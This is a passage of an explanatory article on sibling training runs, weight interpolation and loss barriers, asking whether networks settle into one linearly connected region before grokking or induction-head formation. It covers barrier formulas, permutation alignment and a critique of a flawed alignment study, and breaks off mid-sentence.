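# Sibling runs and weight interpolation across grokking and induction-head formation

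## Two late changes in training, and the claim that the outcome is settled early

Neural networks mostly improve gradually as they train, but some abilities appear abruptly. In grokking, a network quickly fits its training examples but starts to answer unseen examples correctly only much later. Language models also change abruptly when they form induction heads, components that copy repeated patterns in a text. Other experiments, mostly on image classifiers, suggest that a network settles early into one region of possible weight settings, and that the randomness of the remaining training steps does not move it to another. These findings seem to be in tension. Researchers can test whether the region is still settled early in networks that later change abruptly by copying a network partway through training, training the copies separately, and comparing the results.

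### What training does

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights, listed in a fixed order, are the network's coordinates in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. Training moves the network through this space.

The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on a set of examples. At each training step, an optimizer, the rule for updating the weights, makes the small change that would lower the loss fastest. The examples used for these updates are the training set. The experimenter keeps a separate test set (or validation set) out of the updates to check whether the network has learned anything beyond the training examples. A network that has only memorized its training examples has a low training loss and a high test loss.

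Computing the loss on every training example at every step takes a lot of computation, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step uses a small random batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Training for image classifiers usually also alters each picture at random, for instance by cropping or mirroring it. SGD noise is the randomness from the order of the data and from these alterations. Two runs that start from identical weights but have different SGD noise take different paths through weight space.

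Many training recipes add weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight towards zero. In AdamW, the optimizer that most grokking experiments use, each step subtracts $\eta\lambda\theta$ from a weight $\theta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of the steps) and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With the common grokking settings of $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight loses a thousandth of its value per step and halves in about 700 steps, unless the gradient updates counteract the decay. Among networks that fit the training set equally well, weight decay therefore favors those with smaller weights.

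A checkpoint is a saved state of a network during training. Branching experiments need more than the weights, because AdamW also keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight, and a run restarted without them behaves differently for reasons unrelated to noise. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, saved the weights along with the states of the optimizer, the random-number generator and the data sampling.

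### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to fill in the blanks of operation tables. One of the operations was modular addition, which works like arithmetic on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0, 100 plus 50 is 37. The network receives the two numbers and an equals sign and has to produce the sum. Each number is given as an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 51 comes after 50 or that 50 is a quantity. The network can therefore learn how the symbols relate only from the equations in its training set, which are a random portion of the table. The remaining equations serve as the test.

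Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network had memorized these roughly 3,800 pairs by around epoch 1,400, but test accuracy on the other 8,900 or so didn't climb to nearly 100% until after about epoch 10,000. During the plateau in between, the network does little better than guessing on the test pairs. With 113 possible answers, guessing is right less than 1% of the time.

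The delay can be far longer. In the best-known curve from Power and colleagues, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect before step 1,000, but its validation accuracy took nearly a million steps to get there. Power and colleagues left out weight decay in that run to show how late generalization can begin. Most of their other runs used weight decay, which more than halved the amount of data the network needed compared with most other changes they tried. The networks of Nanda and colleagues, however, did not grok at all without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a pressure towards simpler solutions).

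The two set-ups differ in several ways that might account for this. For example, Power and colleagues trained on random batches, whereas Nanda and colleagues used the entire training set at every step. This difference also matters for branching experiments. Full-batch training has no data-order noise, so two copies of one complete checkpoint would follow the same path unless the experimenter deliberately introduced a difference.

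Grokking also depends on how much of the table the network trains on. With a large portion, training and test accuracy rise together and there is almost no plateau. As the portion nears the smallest that works, the delay grows quickly. For the task of composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that removing one more percent of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%.

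How sudden the change is depends on what one measures. Nanda and colleagues found that their trained network adds by converting each number into rotations around a circle, at five particular frequencies. They then deleted those frequencies from the network's outputs at earlier epochs and measured how much the loss on the training pairs rose. This increase grew smoothly between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while test loss stayed flat. The visible jump in test performance came only afterwards, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution. A checkpoint from the middle of the plateau may therefore already contain a good part of the later solution, even though its test accuracy doesn't show it.

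### Induction heads

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention heads let each position draw on information from earlier positions. In the sequence A B … A, an induction head at the final A attends to B, the token that came after the earlier A, and makes the model more likely to predict B again. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

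Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads in different layers. The first head copies into each position the identity of the previous token. When a token A appears again, the induction head can then find the earlier position marked "preceded by A", which holds B, and copy B as the prediction for the next token. The rule works for any A and B, so the researchers could test for it with repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help. In standard transformers the circuit needs at least two layers, and one-layer models never formed it.

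Across models of many sizes, induction heads appeared in a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, and the models became much better at using earlier text in the same window. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage, which rose from under 0.15 nats (the unit of the loss) to about 0.4 and then stayed there. The training loss also shows a visible bump at that point. This is a large effect, because the curve averages over so many tokens that most single abilities would not visibly change it. In the opening paragraph of Harry Potter, the models improved at completing "Dursleys", a name the passage repeats, and got worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always led to "Dursley" earlier in the passage.

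More recent work ties the timing to the training recipe. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the number of updates before the heads emerge as

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in each. Model size turned out not to matter, across models from 50 million to 7 billion weights. For batches of 16 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Larger batches bring the heads forward when one counts updates and delay them when one counts tokens.

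Olsson and colleagues put the window for induction-head formation at perhaps 1–2% of the way through a large model's training. That is early by most standards, and late only in the sense that the model has already learned a good deal. Grokking is late in a stronger sense, since it begins long after the training loss has stopped indicating that anything remains to be learned.

### The claim of early commitment

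Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked how much SGD noise affects where training ends. They trained an image classifier up to some step k, copied it, and trained the two copies to the end with different data orders and random alterations of the images. The original is the parent run, the copies are sibling runs, and k is the branch point. They then tested networks whose weights were weighted averages of the two siblings' weights. These networks lie on the straight line between the siblings in weight space. If error stays flat along the line, with no barrier, the siblings are linearly connected, and the checkpoint at step k is stable to SGD noise.

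An average of two good networks can be useless, because the siblings may encode similar solutions in incompatible ways. But Frankle and colleagues found that averaging worked from a point within the first fifth of training, even for their large image classifiers. They concluded that from then on the outcome of training "is determined to a linearly connected region", meaning a set of low-loss networks joined by straight lines along which the loss stays low. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) use the term "loss basin" in the same sense in *The Butterfly Effect*.

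Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) make a stronger version of the claim in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. They describe a short chaotic phase, lasting two to three epochs in their image classifiers, that determines the basin where training will end. *Model Merging* (2026), a work on combining trained networks by operations on their weights, still presents this as the established result for standard vision models.

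### Why the two seem to conflict

Grokking seems to directly contradict the claim about image classifiers that the region is settled early in training. A network on the grokking plateau gets almost every unseen sum wrong, and some thousands of epochs later it gets almost all of them right. One would naturally expect networks that behave so differently to be in different regions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) describes grokking this way, as a transition from a memorizing basin to a generalizing one.

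Part of it is vocabulary. Cullen and colleagues distinguish their basins by a quantity called the local learning coefficient. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss lies within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ gets small, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient (unrelated to the strength of weight decay), so a smaller coefficient means more room around the solution. This definition doesn't involve straight lines between solutions, so two solutions with different coefficients may or may not be linearly connected, and one has to interpolate between them to find out.

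Frankle and colleagues compared siblings with each other at the end of training, but did not check whether the siblings had stayed near the parent they branched from. Two siblings can end in the same region even when both have moved far from the branch point. Learning also continues after a network settles on a region. Fort and colleagues report that their networks' internal features kept changing at a steady rate after the chaotic phase ended.

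The two bodies of evidence also come from different kinds of training. The image classifiers were not chosen for having a long plateau followed by an abrupt rise, so their stability provides little direct evidence about networks that do. Induction heads form 1–2% of the way through training, which might be before a language model has settled into a region. In that case there would be no conflict to explain.

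For a transition that comes after the branch point, there are three possibilities:

- The network stays in one linearly connected region throughout. Its behavior changes a great deal, but a straight low-loss line still joins the network from before the transition to the network after it.
- All siblings move to a new region together. They end up linearly connected to one another, with a barrier between them and the checkpoint they started from.
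- The siblings split. Each goes through the transition, but SGD noise sends them to regions that a barrier separates, even if they perform equally well on the test set.

In grokking, whether a network is in a low-loss region can depend on which loss is used. A network on the plateau has low training loss but high test loss, so it can be in such a region only if the region is defined by training loss.

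An experimenter can tell the three apart with a forked-run experiment, a term used in the interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The experimenter branches several siblings from a checkpoint before the transition, gives each its own SGD noise, and trains them all until the transition is over. Interpolating between the siblings then shows whether they split, and interpolating from each sibling back to the checkpoint shows whether it left the region where it began.

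## How sibling runs are made and how a loss barrier is measured

The branching procedure goes back to Frankle and colleagues, who call it instability analysis. For a network with a transition ahead of it, the procedure has six steps:

1. Train the parent run to the branch point, step k.
2. Save a complete checkpoint, with the optimizer and random states as well as the weights.
3. Load this state into two or more copies and introduce one difference between them.
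4. Train the copies separately until the transition is over.
5. Take two of the siblings and build networks along the straight line between their weights.
6. Measure the loss of these networks and subtract a baseline from the highest value. The remainder is the loss barrier.

To check the copying, researchers need to confirm that two copies trained with no difference between them end with identical weights. Kwok and colleagues confirmed this after forcing the hardware to compute deterministically. Without that setting, a graphics processor may round slightly differently from one run to the next. Such small differences matter early in training. When Kwok and colleagues changed a single weight of an image classifier at initialization, by much less than the hardware's own variation, the two siblings ended with a barrier between them.

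One pair of siblings is also only one sample. Frankle and colleagues averaged over nine combinations, from three initializations with three runs each. Siblings that branch late have less time to drift apart, and a copy made at the last step is trivially stable, so Frankle and colleagues also controlled for the remaining training time.

### Three ways to make siblings differ

The most direct choice is to give each sibling a new data order, and new random data augmentation if the recipe uses it, for all the remaining steps. Rerunning training from the checkpoint would produce this kind of difference, and "stable to SGD noise" refers to it. The experimenter has little control over the noise because the batch size and learning rate fix its strength. The noise also acts at every step, so a barrier at the end cannot be used to tell when the siblings diverged. In full-batch training, a new data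 order has no effect.

Kwok and colleagues instead disturbed one copy once and then trained both copies on identical batches in an identical order. If $\theta_k$ are the weights at the branch point, the disturbed copy starts from

$$\theta_k' = \theta_k + \sigma\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random direction in weight space and $\sigma$ is the size of the disturbance. They scaled $\varepsilon$ so that $\sigma = 0.01$ moves the network by about 1% of the size of its initial weights. For the direction they used either the gradient from one extra batch, which imitates a single additional training step, or Gaussian noise with the same spread as the random initial weights. The disturbance happens at a known step and can be far smaller or far larger than ordinary training noise. The Gaussian version would also work in full-batch training.

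When Kwok and colleagues scaled their single disturbance to the size of the noise in one training step, the resulting barriers were a lower bound on those from fresh noise at every step. If one small disturbance separates the siblings, fresh noise at every step should separate them too, but siblings that stay together after one disturbance could still separate under thousands of steps of fresh noise.

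A third option is to change a training setting for a while and then restore it. Lin and Wang did this with short pulses of stronger or weaker weight decay, and compared each branch with the run that had no pulse. Unlike random noise, a pulse pushes the network in a direction the experimenter chooses. Restoring the setting matters because two networks trained to the end under different weight decay would head toward different solutions anyway. A pulse can also make a network generalize earlier or later, so the experimenter has to decide when to compare the two runs.

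### Two formulas for the barrier

For two siblings with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the networks on the line between them are

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ every weight is the average of the two siblings' weights. The experimenter evaluates each mixed network on a set of examples without training it further, which takes little compute compared with training the siblings. Frankle and colleagues used 30 values of $\alpha$, Kwok and colleagues 11, and Lin and Wang 51. Networks with batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network using stored averages, need extra passes over the data at every value of $\alpha$, because those averages no longer fit the mixed weights. Kwok and colleagues avoided this by using a different kind of normalization.

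Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) note in *BUMP* that the highest loss usually lies near the midpoint. A coarse grid is therefore often good enough, though the curve can have finer structure. For pairs of very wide image classifiers, they found that moving a tenth of the way from one network towards the other raised test accuracy by about 0.18 percentage points on average, even though accuracy dropped further along the line. Effects this small hardly matter when testing only whether a barrier exists.

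There are two common ways to turn the curve into a single number. Frankle and colleagues subtract the average of the two endpoints from the peak:

$$B_{\text{mean}} = \max_\alpha L(\theta_\alpha) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(\theta_1) + L(\theta_2)\big]$$

They stated this for the error rate, the share of wrong answers, but it works the same way with the loss $L$. The second formula, which *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) credits to Entezari and colleagues (2022), uses a sloping baseline. At each point it subtracts the loss one would expect if the loss changed evenly from one endpoint to the other:

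$$B_{\text{line}} = \max_\alpha \Big( L(\theta_\alpha) - \big[(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta_1) + \alpha\,L(\theta_2)\big] \Big)$$

Kwok and colleagues chose the second formula because it follows from the definition of a convex function. Such a function is bowl-shaped, and between any two points it never rises above the straight line joining its values at those points. If $B_{\text{line}}$ is above zero, the two networks do not lie in the same bowl.

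Suppose one network has a loss of 0.2 and the other a loss of 1.0, and the loss rises evenly between them. The peak is 1.0, at the worse endpoint, and the average of the endpoints is 0.6, so $B_{\text{mean}}$ is 0.4. But the loss never exceeds the sloping baseline, so $B_{\text{line}}$ is 0. Other paths between the same two endpoints give different results:

| Path from a loss of 0.2 to a loss of 1.0 | $B_{\text{mean}}$ | $B_{\text{line}}$ |
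|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly | 0.4 | 0 |
| Rises to 1.0 within the first tenth, then stays there | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| Rises evenly to 1.4 at the midpoint, then falls evenly to 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

$B_{\text{mean}}$ is the same for both paths, although only on the second does the loss rise steeply right next to the better network. On any path, $B_{\text{mean}}$ is at least half the gap between the endpoint losses. The two formulas never differ by more than half that gap, because the sloping baseline is never further than that from its midpoint. The choice of formula therefore makes almost no difference for two siblings that have finished training with nearly equal losses, and Kiss and colleagues define $B_{\text{mean}}$ only for networks of about equal loss. At a transition the gap can be large, so a $B_{\text{mean}}$ of 0.4 may reflect only a steady slope from one endpoint's loss to the other's.

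$B_{\text{line}}$ can be zero even when both networks have a high loss, such as 1.0, because it measures only the hump in loss between them. Two networks belong to the same linearly connected region only if there is no hump and the loss is low at both ends.

Measured barriers are rarely exactly zero, so the experimenter also needs a threshold. Frankle and colleagues counted a checkpoint as stable when the rise in error was under 2%. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, say that experimenters usually set the threshold at the noise expected from estimating the loss on a limited number of examples.

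### Choices that matter at a transition

Frankle and colleagues found nearly the same barriers on training and test examples for their small image classifiers. In grokking the two can differ greatly, and test error is close to useless for measuring barriers during the plateau. In addition modulo 113, two networks on the plateau both have a test error of about 99%, and no network on the line between them can have an error above 100%. The barrier in test error is therefore below the 2% threshold for any two plateau networks, even unrelated ones.

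Test loss does not have this ceiling, since a network can become more and more confident in wrong answers, but it can still differ from training loss. Lin and Wang repeated their pulses in a task that used $\ell_1$ regularization, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The test-loss barrier between the pulsed and unpulsed runs was near zero for most branch points, while the training-loss barrier was clearly present for early branch points and collapsed only for late ones. Test loss alone would have suggested that the runs were connected almost throughout. Kwok and colleagues report training loss, reasoning that training takes place in the landscape of that loss. For a grokking experiment, it seems best to report both.

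The experimenter also has to decide when to compare the siblings. Frankle and colleagues compared theirs at equal steps, mostly at the end of training, and for two of their networks at every epoch as well. This works naturally when siblings improve at about the same pace, but it is awkward when one may generalize thousands of epochs before the other. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) trained 16 networks on 40% of the table for addition modulo 113, each from its own random initial weights, and stopped a run once its test accuracy had stayed at 99% or more for 1,000 epochs. The runs stopped between epochs 4,372 and 26,838. Siblings from one checkpoint share part of their history, so the spread in their stopping times is presumably smaller, but it may still be considerable.

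If one sibling has generalized and the other hasn't, a comparison at equal steps puts a large gap in test loss between the endpoints, and at least half of that gap goes straight into $B_{\text{mean}}$. Lin and Wang therefore matched their networks by accuracy, taking from each run the first checkpoint with 95% test accuracy. This has costs too:

- The two checkpoints have had different amounts of training, and one may have been under weight decay for much longer than the other.
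- The first checkpoint above 95% is still in the middle of the change, so a barrier there might disappear, or grow, as training goes on.
- Some runs may never reach the target. With 30% of the table, 11 of the 16 networks of Opus and Lu generalized within the limit of 40,000 epochs, the earliest at epoch 28,861. Leaving out the other five would restrict the comparison to the faster runs.

If the budget allows, one can keep training both siblings well past the later transition and also compare them at the same final step.

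All of this depends on saving the right checkpoints. Opus and Lu planned to save each network when it first reached a milestone, plus an archive copy every 500 epochs. But their code saved a checkpoint only after the milestone had held for a while, so the plateau checkpoints were 499 epochs late and the generalized ones 999 epochs late. They never implemented the archive, so they could not recover the intended states. Saving regularly takes few resources, particularly for networks this small.

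Finally, one can compare two siblings with each other or a checkpoint with its own descendant. In the second case, the endpoints almost always have unequal loss. Earlier work, which Sharma and colleagues summarize, found that error falls steadily along the straight line between two points of the same training run. For such a path, $B_{\text{mean}}$ equals half the gap between the endpoints, as in the first row of the table, and would suggest a barrier even though the loss never rises. $B_{\text{line}}$ is the better measure here. On the grokking plateau, training loss also helps because it is already low at both ends.

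Measuring the barrier between two siblings cannot replace measuring the barrier from their shared checkpoint to each sibling, or vice versa. Low barriers from the checkpoint do not guarantee a low barrier between the siblings. For example, if the checkpoint sits at a bend in a valley of low loss, the siblings can move straight along the two arms without the loss rising, yet the straight line between their final positions crosses the hill between the arms.

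The barrier is also only one way to compare two networks. Frankle and colleagues tried the distance between the siblings' weights and the number of examples the siblings classified differently. In their full-size networks, neither measure changed distinctly at the branch point where the barrier vanished. Counting disagreements has an additional problem in grokking. Opus and Lu found that their 16 networks agreed on 2.3% of the unseen sums on average during the plateau and on all of them after generalizing. Full agreement was inevitable once every network had reached 100% accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the networks compute their answers in the same way.

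### Networks that differ only in the order of their units

Two networks can have a high barrier between them even if they learned the same things. Each layer of a network consists of units, which combine incoming signals and pass the result on, and the order of the units is arbitrary. Reordering them, along with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, a property called permutation symmetry.

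A tiny network shows why it matters for averaging. Let a unit output its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, which is the common ReLU rule, written $[z]_+$. Take a network with two such units:

$$f(x) = v_1\,[w_1 x]_+ + v_2\,[w_2 x]_+$$

With $w = (1, -1)$ and $v = (1, 1)$, the network computes the absolute value of $x$. Swapping the two units gives $w = (-1, 1)$ with the same $v$, and the network still computes the absolute value of $x$. The average of these two networks has $w = (0, 0)$, so it outputs zero for every $x$.

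Real networks have vastly more orderings. A layer of 512 units can be arranged in $512!$ ways, a number with more than a thousand digits. Sharma and colleagues write the operation out for an ordinary layer, which computes $x_i = \sigma(W_i x_{i-1} + b_i)$ from the previous layer's output $x_{i-1}$. Here $W_i$ is a matrix of connection weights, $b_i$ is a list of biases (a constant that each unit adds to its input) and $\sigma$ is a rule like ReLU. If $P_i$ is the matrix that reorders the units of layer $i$, the reordered network has

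$$W_i' = P_i W_i P_{i-1}^{\top}, \qquad b_i' = P_i b_i.$$

The first equation moves each unit's incoming weights to the unit's new position and accounts for any reordering of the layer below. The second moves the biases along with the units. The order of the network's inputs and outputs stays fixed.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that networks trained by SGD from different initializations are linearly connected once these reorderings are accounted for. Ainsworth and colleagues (2023) then introduced Git Re-Basin, a family of algorithms for finding such reorderings. The best-known one, weight matching, looks for the reordering of one network that brings its weights as close as possible to the other's. Finding the best reordering is intractable, so the algorithms find a good one instead. Ainsworth and colleagues used them to remove the barrier between independently trained image classifiers.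 According to Kiss and colleagues, this worked only for networks with layer normalization that were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Later work extended the method to batch normalization and, by allowing a broader class of symmetries, to transformers. Width alone may even remove much of the barrier. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that averages of sufficiently wide networks match the originals without any reordering.

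Sharma and colleagues argue that existing experiments support only a weak form of the conjecture, called weak connectivity, in which each pair of networks needs its own reordering. Under strong connectivity, one reordering per network connects all of them at once. If only the weak form holds, one can average a pair of networks, but averaging three or more may still fail.

Siblings start with their units in the same order, so if they branch late they probably don't need aligning. If they branch early, before units have settled into roles, the same role could end up in different units in each sibling. A barrier would then reflect the order of the units rather than a difference in what the siblings learned. To check for this, the experimenter reorders one sibling's units to match the other's and measures the barrier again.

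Kwok and colleagues applied weight matching to image classifiers that they had disturbed at different stages of training, and it did not lower the barriers at all. They take this as a sign that the siblings had learned different functions, because the same method does reduce barriers between networks from different initializations. They could not rule out that a better search would have succeeded. In the transformers they tested, the search left every unit in its original position.

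If some reordering removes the barrier, the siblings are connected up to the order of their units, however the experimenter found the reordering. If the search fails, such a reordering may still exist, and Sharma and colleagues explicitly decline to count failures as evidence either way. They also found that weight matching relies on large weights, which appear only later in training, so it is least dependable on very early checkpoints. In their experiments, a single reordering connected two training runs at every stage. To compare whole runs, an experimenter can therefore search for the reordering once, on the finished networks, and apply it to the earlier checkpoints.

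Networks have symmetries besides reordering. In the example above, the network still computes the absolute value of $x$ if we multiply $w$ by 100 and divide $v$ by 100. But averaging these weights with the originals gives $w = (50.5, -50.5)$ and $v = (0.505, 0.505)$, which make the output about 25 times too large. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, because of such rescaling, the barrier between two equally good solutions can be arbitrarily large, under some assumptions even after reordering. SGD may rarely reach such unevenly scaled solutions, which would explain why experiments find low barriers anyway. Attention heads have further symmetries, which matter when the transition is induction-head formation.

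### An alignment that changed the networks

Opus and Lu's study shows how alignment can fail unnoticed. They trained 64 networks in four groups of 16 to find out whether the networks' weights resemble one another differently after grokking than before it. For each pair, they reordered one network's units to match the other's, then computed the overlap, a measure of how similarly the two sets of weights point. The networks were not siblings, since each started from its own random weights and shared no training history with the others. The study therefore cannot show whether copies of one checkpoint would end up together. The separate starts also made alignment necessary, because the units had no reason to be in a common order.

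The alignment code moved the weights but not the biases, so it applied the first equation above and skipped the second. If the first unit of the small network has a bias of $-1$, the network computes $[x-1]_+ + [-x]_+$, which is 1 at $x = 2$. Swapping the two units but leaving the bias in first place gives $[-x-1]_+ + [x]_+$, which is 2 at $x = 2$. Every bias that Opus and Lu examined in their networks was nonzero. The "aligned" network therefore computed a different function from the trained one, and every overlap they calculated from it was affected by the error.

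They had run a control, but it could not detect this. They scrambled a network with their reordering code, then used the alignment to restore it, and got an overlap of 1.000000, against $-0.010$ without alignment. Because the same faulty code did both the scrambling and the restoring, this showed only that the operation was reversible. They would have found the problem immediately if they had fed the same inputs to a network before and after reordering and checked that the outputs matched. Anyone who aligns networks should run this test first.

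Opus and Lu's preregistered test gave no verdict, formally because every pair failed a separate precision requirement. Each overlap had to agree to within one part in a million between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, even though ordinary rounding over the network's 227,313 weights would produce differences dozens of times larger. The tolerance was arguably too strict, but relaxing it would not make the result valid, because the alignment was faulty.

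Even so, in the group with 40% of the table, the spread of the overlaps was about 5.6 times larger after grokking than during the plateau. This might be a real change in how the solutions relate to each other. But the quality of the faulty alignment could also differ between plateau and generalized networks, which could produce the same widening or hide a different one. Opus and Lu planned a control using networks trained on random labels and compared at matching epochs. It might have separated the effect of grokking from the effect of longer training, but they never analyzed its overlaps.

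Sibling experiments are less prone to this kind of error because the barrier between unaligned siblings is already informative, and measuring it requires no reordering code. It makes sense to report that barrier first and the barrier after alignment as a second measurement.

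## When networks become stable to training noise

Frankle and colleagues ran their branching experiment on five image classifiers. LeNet (266,000 weights) classifies the handwritten digits of MNIST. ResNet-20 (274,000 weights) and VGG-16 (14.7 million weights) sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 sort the more than one million photographs of ImageNet into a thousand categories. The barriers below are in error rate, averaged over nine pairs of siblings.

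When the siblings branched before any training, only LeNet was stable, with error rising by less than a percentage point along the line. For the other four networks, the worst mixtures of two siblings did no better than random guessing, even though each sibling was a good classifier by itself. Moving the branch point later shrank the barrier, which fell below the 2% threshold well before the end of training:

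| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | about 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | about 33% | 22% |

The barrier shrinks gradually, so a stricter threshold would give later dates. The dates also come from test images. Using training images instead makes little difference for the small networks, but ResNet-50 then becomes stable later than epoch 18, and Inception-v3 does not become stable at any tested branch point. Training lowers the loss on the training images, so the claim that Inception-v3 commits early is weaker than the 16% in the table suggests.

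### Whether the siblings simply had no time to separate

The test errors in the table suggest that ResNet-20 did not become stable just because it had almost finished learning, since it was still making three times as many mistakes as it would at the end. Frankle and colleagues also measured distances in weight space. When ResNet-20 and VGG-16 became stable, they were closer to their random initial weights than to their final ones. Two ResNet-20 siblings that branched at step 2,000 also moved apart, and by the end of training the distance between them was more than half the distance a network moves over the whole of training. The ImageNet networks were further along when they became stable, and already closer to their final weights than to their initial ones.

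The other worry is that siblings branching at step k of a T-step run train for only T − k more steps. As a control, Frankle and colleagues trained the siblings for a full T steps regardless of k, restarting the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment. This is unsurprising at the branch points that matter most, where the control adds little training. ResNet-20 siblings that branch at step 2,000, for example, train for 63,000 steps instead of 61,000. The difference would be larger for the ImageNet networks, which became stable 16–20% of the way through training, but the control covered only the two CIFAR-10 networks.

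In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Branching SGD Trajectories*, Shapira independently varied the numbers of shared and separate training steps, using small classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. When siblings had shared few steps, the barrier between them grew the longer they trained apart. Past a certain number of shared steps, the barrier stayed low however long they trained apart, although their weights and predictions kept diverging. On CIFAR-10, two siblings branched from a checkpoint with about 50% accuracy both reached around 70% and were still linearly connected. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the barrier was negative for late branch points, meaning that the interpolated networks had a lower loss than the linear interpolation of the siblings' losses.

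These runs were short, and Shapira repeated each only twice. The networks finished with 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 41% on TinyImageNet, and their training and test losses were about equal throughout. None had memorized its training set, so the experiment doesn't cover networks on a grokking plateau.

### Whether siblings stay connected along the way

Measuring the barrier only at the end of training could miss a temporary separation between siblings. Frankle and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 networks epoch by epoch and found that siblings that were linearly connected at the end had generally been connected at every epoch since they branched, even though each copy moved far through weight space.

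They found an exception among pruned networks. In a VGG-16 with only 1.5% of its weights left, siblings that branched at step 1,000 quickly developed a barrier, which then shrank to zero by the end of training. Siblings that branched at step 500 or earlier still had a barrier at the end, and those that branched after step 1,000 were connected throughout, so step 1,000 may be at the boundary between these outcomes. A zero barrier at the end therefore does not guarantee that the siblings were connected all along. To learn what happens during a transition, an experimenter also has to interpolate between siblings during it.

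It may seem odd that siblings can be so far apart with no barrier between them. Singh, Adilova and colleagues, in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, give an approximation that helps. They treat the loss around each finished sibling as a bowl. The slope at the bottom is zero, so the shape of each bowl depends only on its curvature, which the matrices of second derivatives $H_1$ and $H_2$ describe. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the vector from one sibling to the other. At the point $\alpha$ on the line, the first bowl predicts a rise of $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,\Delta\theta^\top H_1 \Delta\theta$ and the second a rise of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2\,\Delta\theta^\top H_2 \Delta\theta$. Averaging the two predictions with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ gives

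$$B(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top\big[\alpha H_1 + (1-\alpha)H_2\big]\Delta\theta.$$

Doubling the distance between the siblings in any fixed direction makes this barrier four times as high. The barrier also depends on how sharply the loss curves in that direction, so siblings that have separated along nearly flat directions can be far apart with almost no barrier between them.

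The approximation is reliable only near the endpoints, and the middle of the line is often far from both. Singh and colleagues claim only that it reproduces the trend qualitatively. They also compare sibling runs to two friends walking down a mountain in fog. If the friends lose each other near the top, they may end up on opposite sides, but if they lose each other near the bottom, they will end up a short walk apart. The first half of the analogy fits the measurements better than the second, because siblings that branch at the stable point often end far apart, though with no loss barrier between them.

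### What still changes after the region is settled

Fort and colleagues repeated the branching experiment on several image classifiers trained for 100 to 200 epochs. Their main estimate is that the chaotic phase ends after two to three epochs, though elsewhere in the paper they give two to five epochs, or 1–10% of training. This roughly matches the earlier result for ResNet-20, since 2,000 steps of 128 images each are about five epochs on CIFAR-10.

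They also tracked the tangent kernel, which records, for any two inputs, how much a small weight update aimed at the output on one of them would also change the output on the other. In symbols,

$$\kappa(x, x') = J(x)\,J(x')^\top$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on $x$ with respect to every weight. If the kernel stayed constant, the network would learn like a linear model with fixed features. In the experiments it changed very quickly at first, slowed down as the barrier between siblings disappeared, and then kept changing at a steady rate.

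To test whether this later change matters, Fort and colleagues trained a network normally up to some epoch and then replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, which fixes the kernel for the rest of training. Switching after three or four epochs gave less than a third of the error of switching at initialization. But the linear version matched a fully trained network only if they waited until somewhere between epochs 30 and 90 of 200. The region had settled long before then, so the network had evidently kept learning useful features inside it.

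Siblings in one region also don't end up as identical classifiers. Fort and colleagues measured this with a function-space distance. They count the share of test examples on which two networks give different answers, then divide by the share expected if the two networks made unrelated errors. For error rates $p$ and $p'$ and $K$ categories, the expected share is

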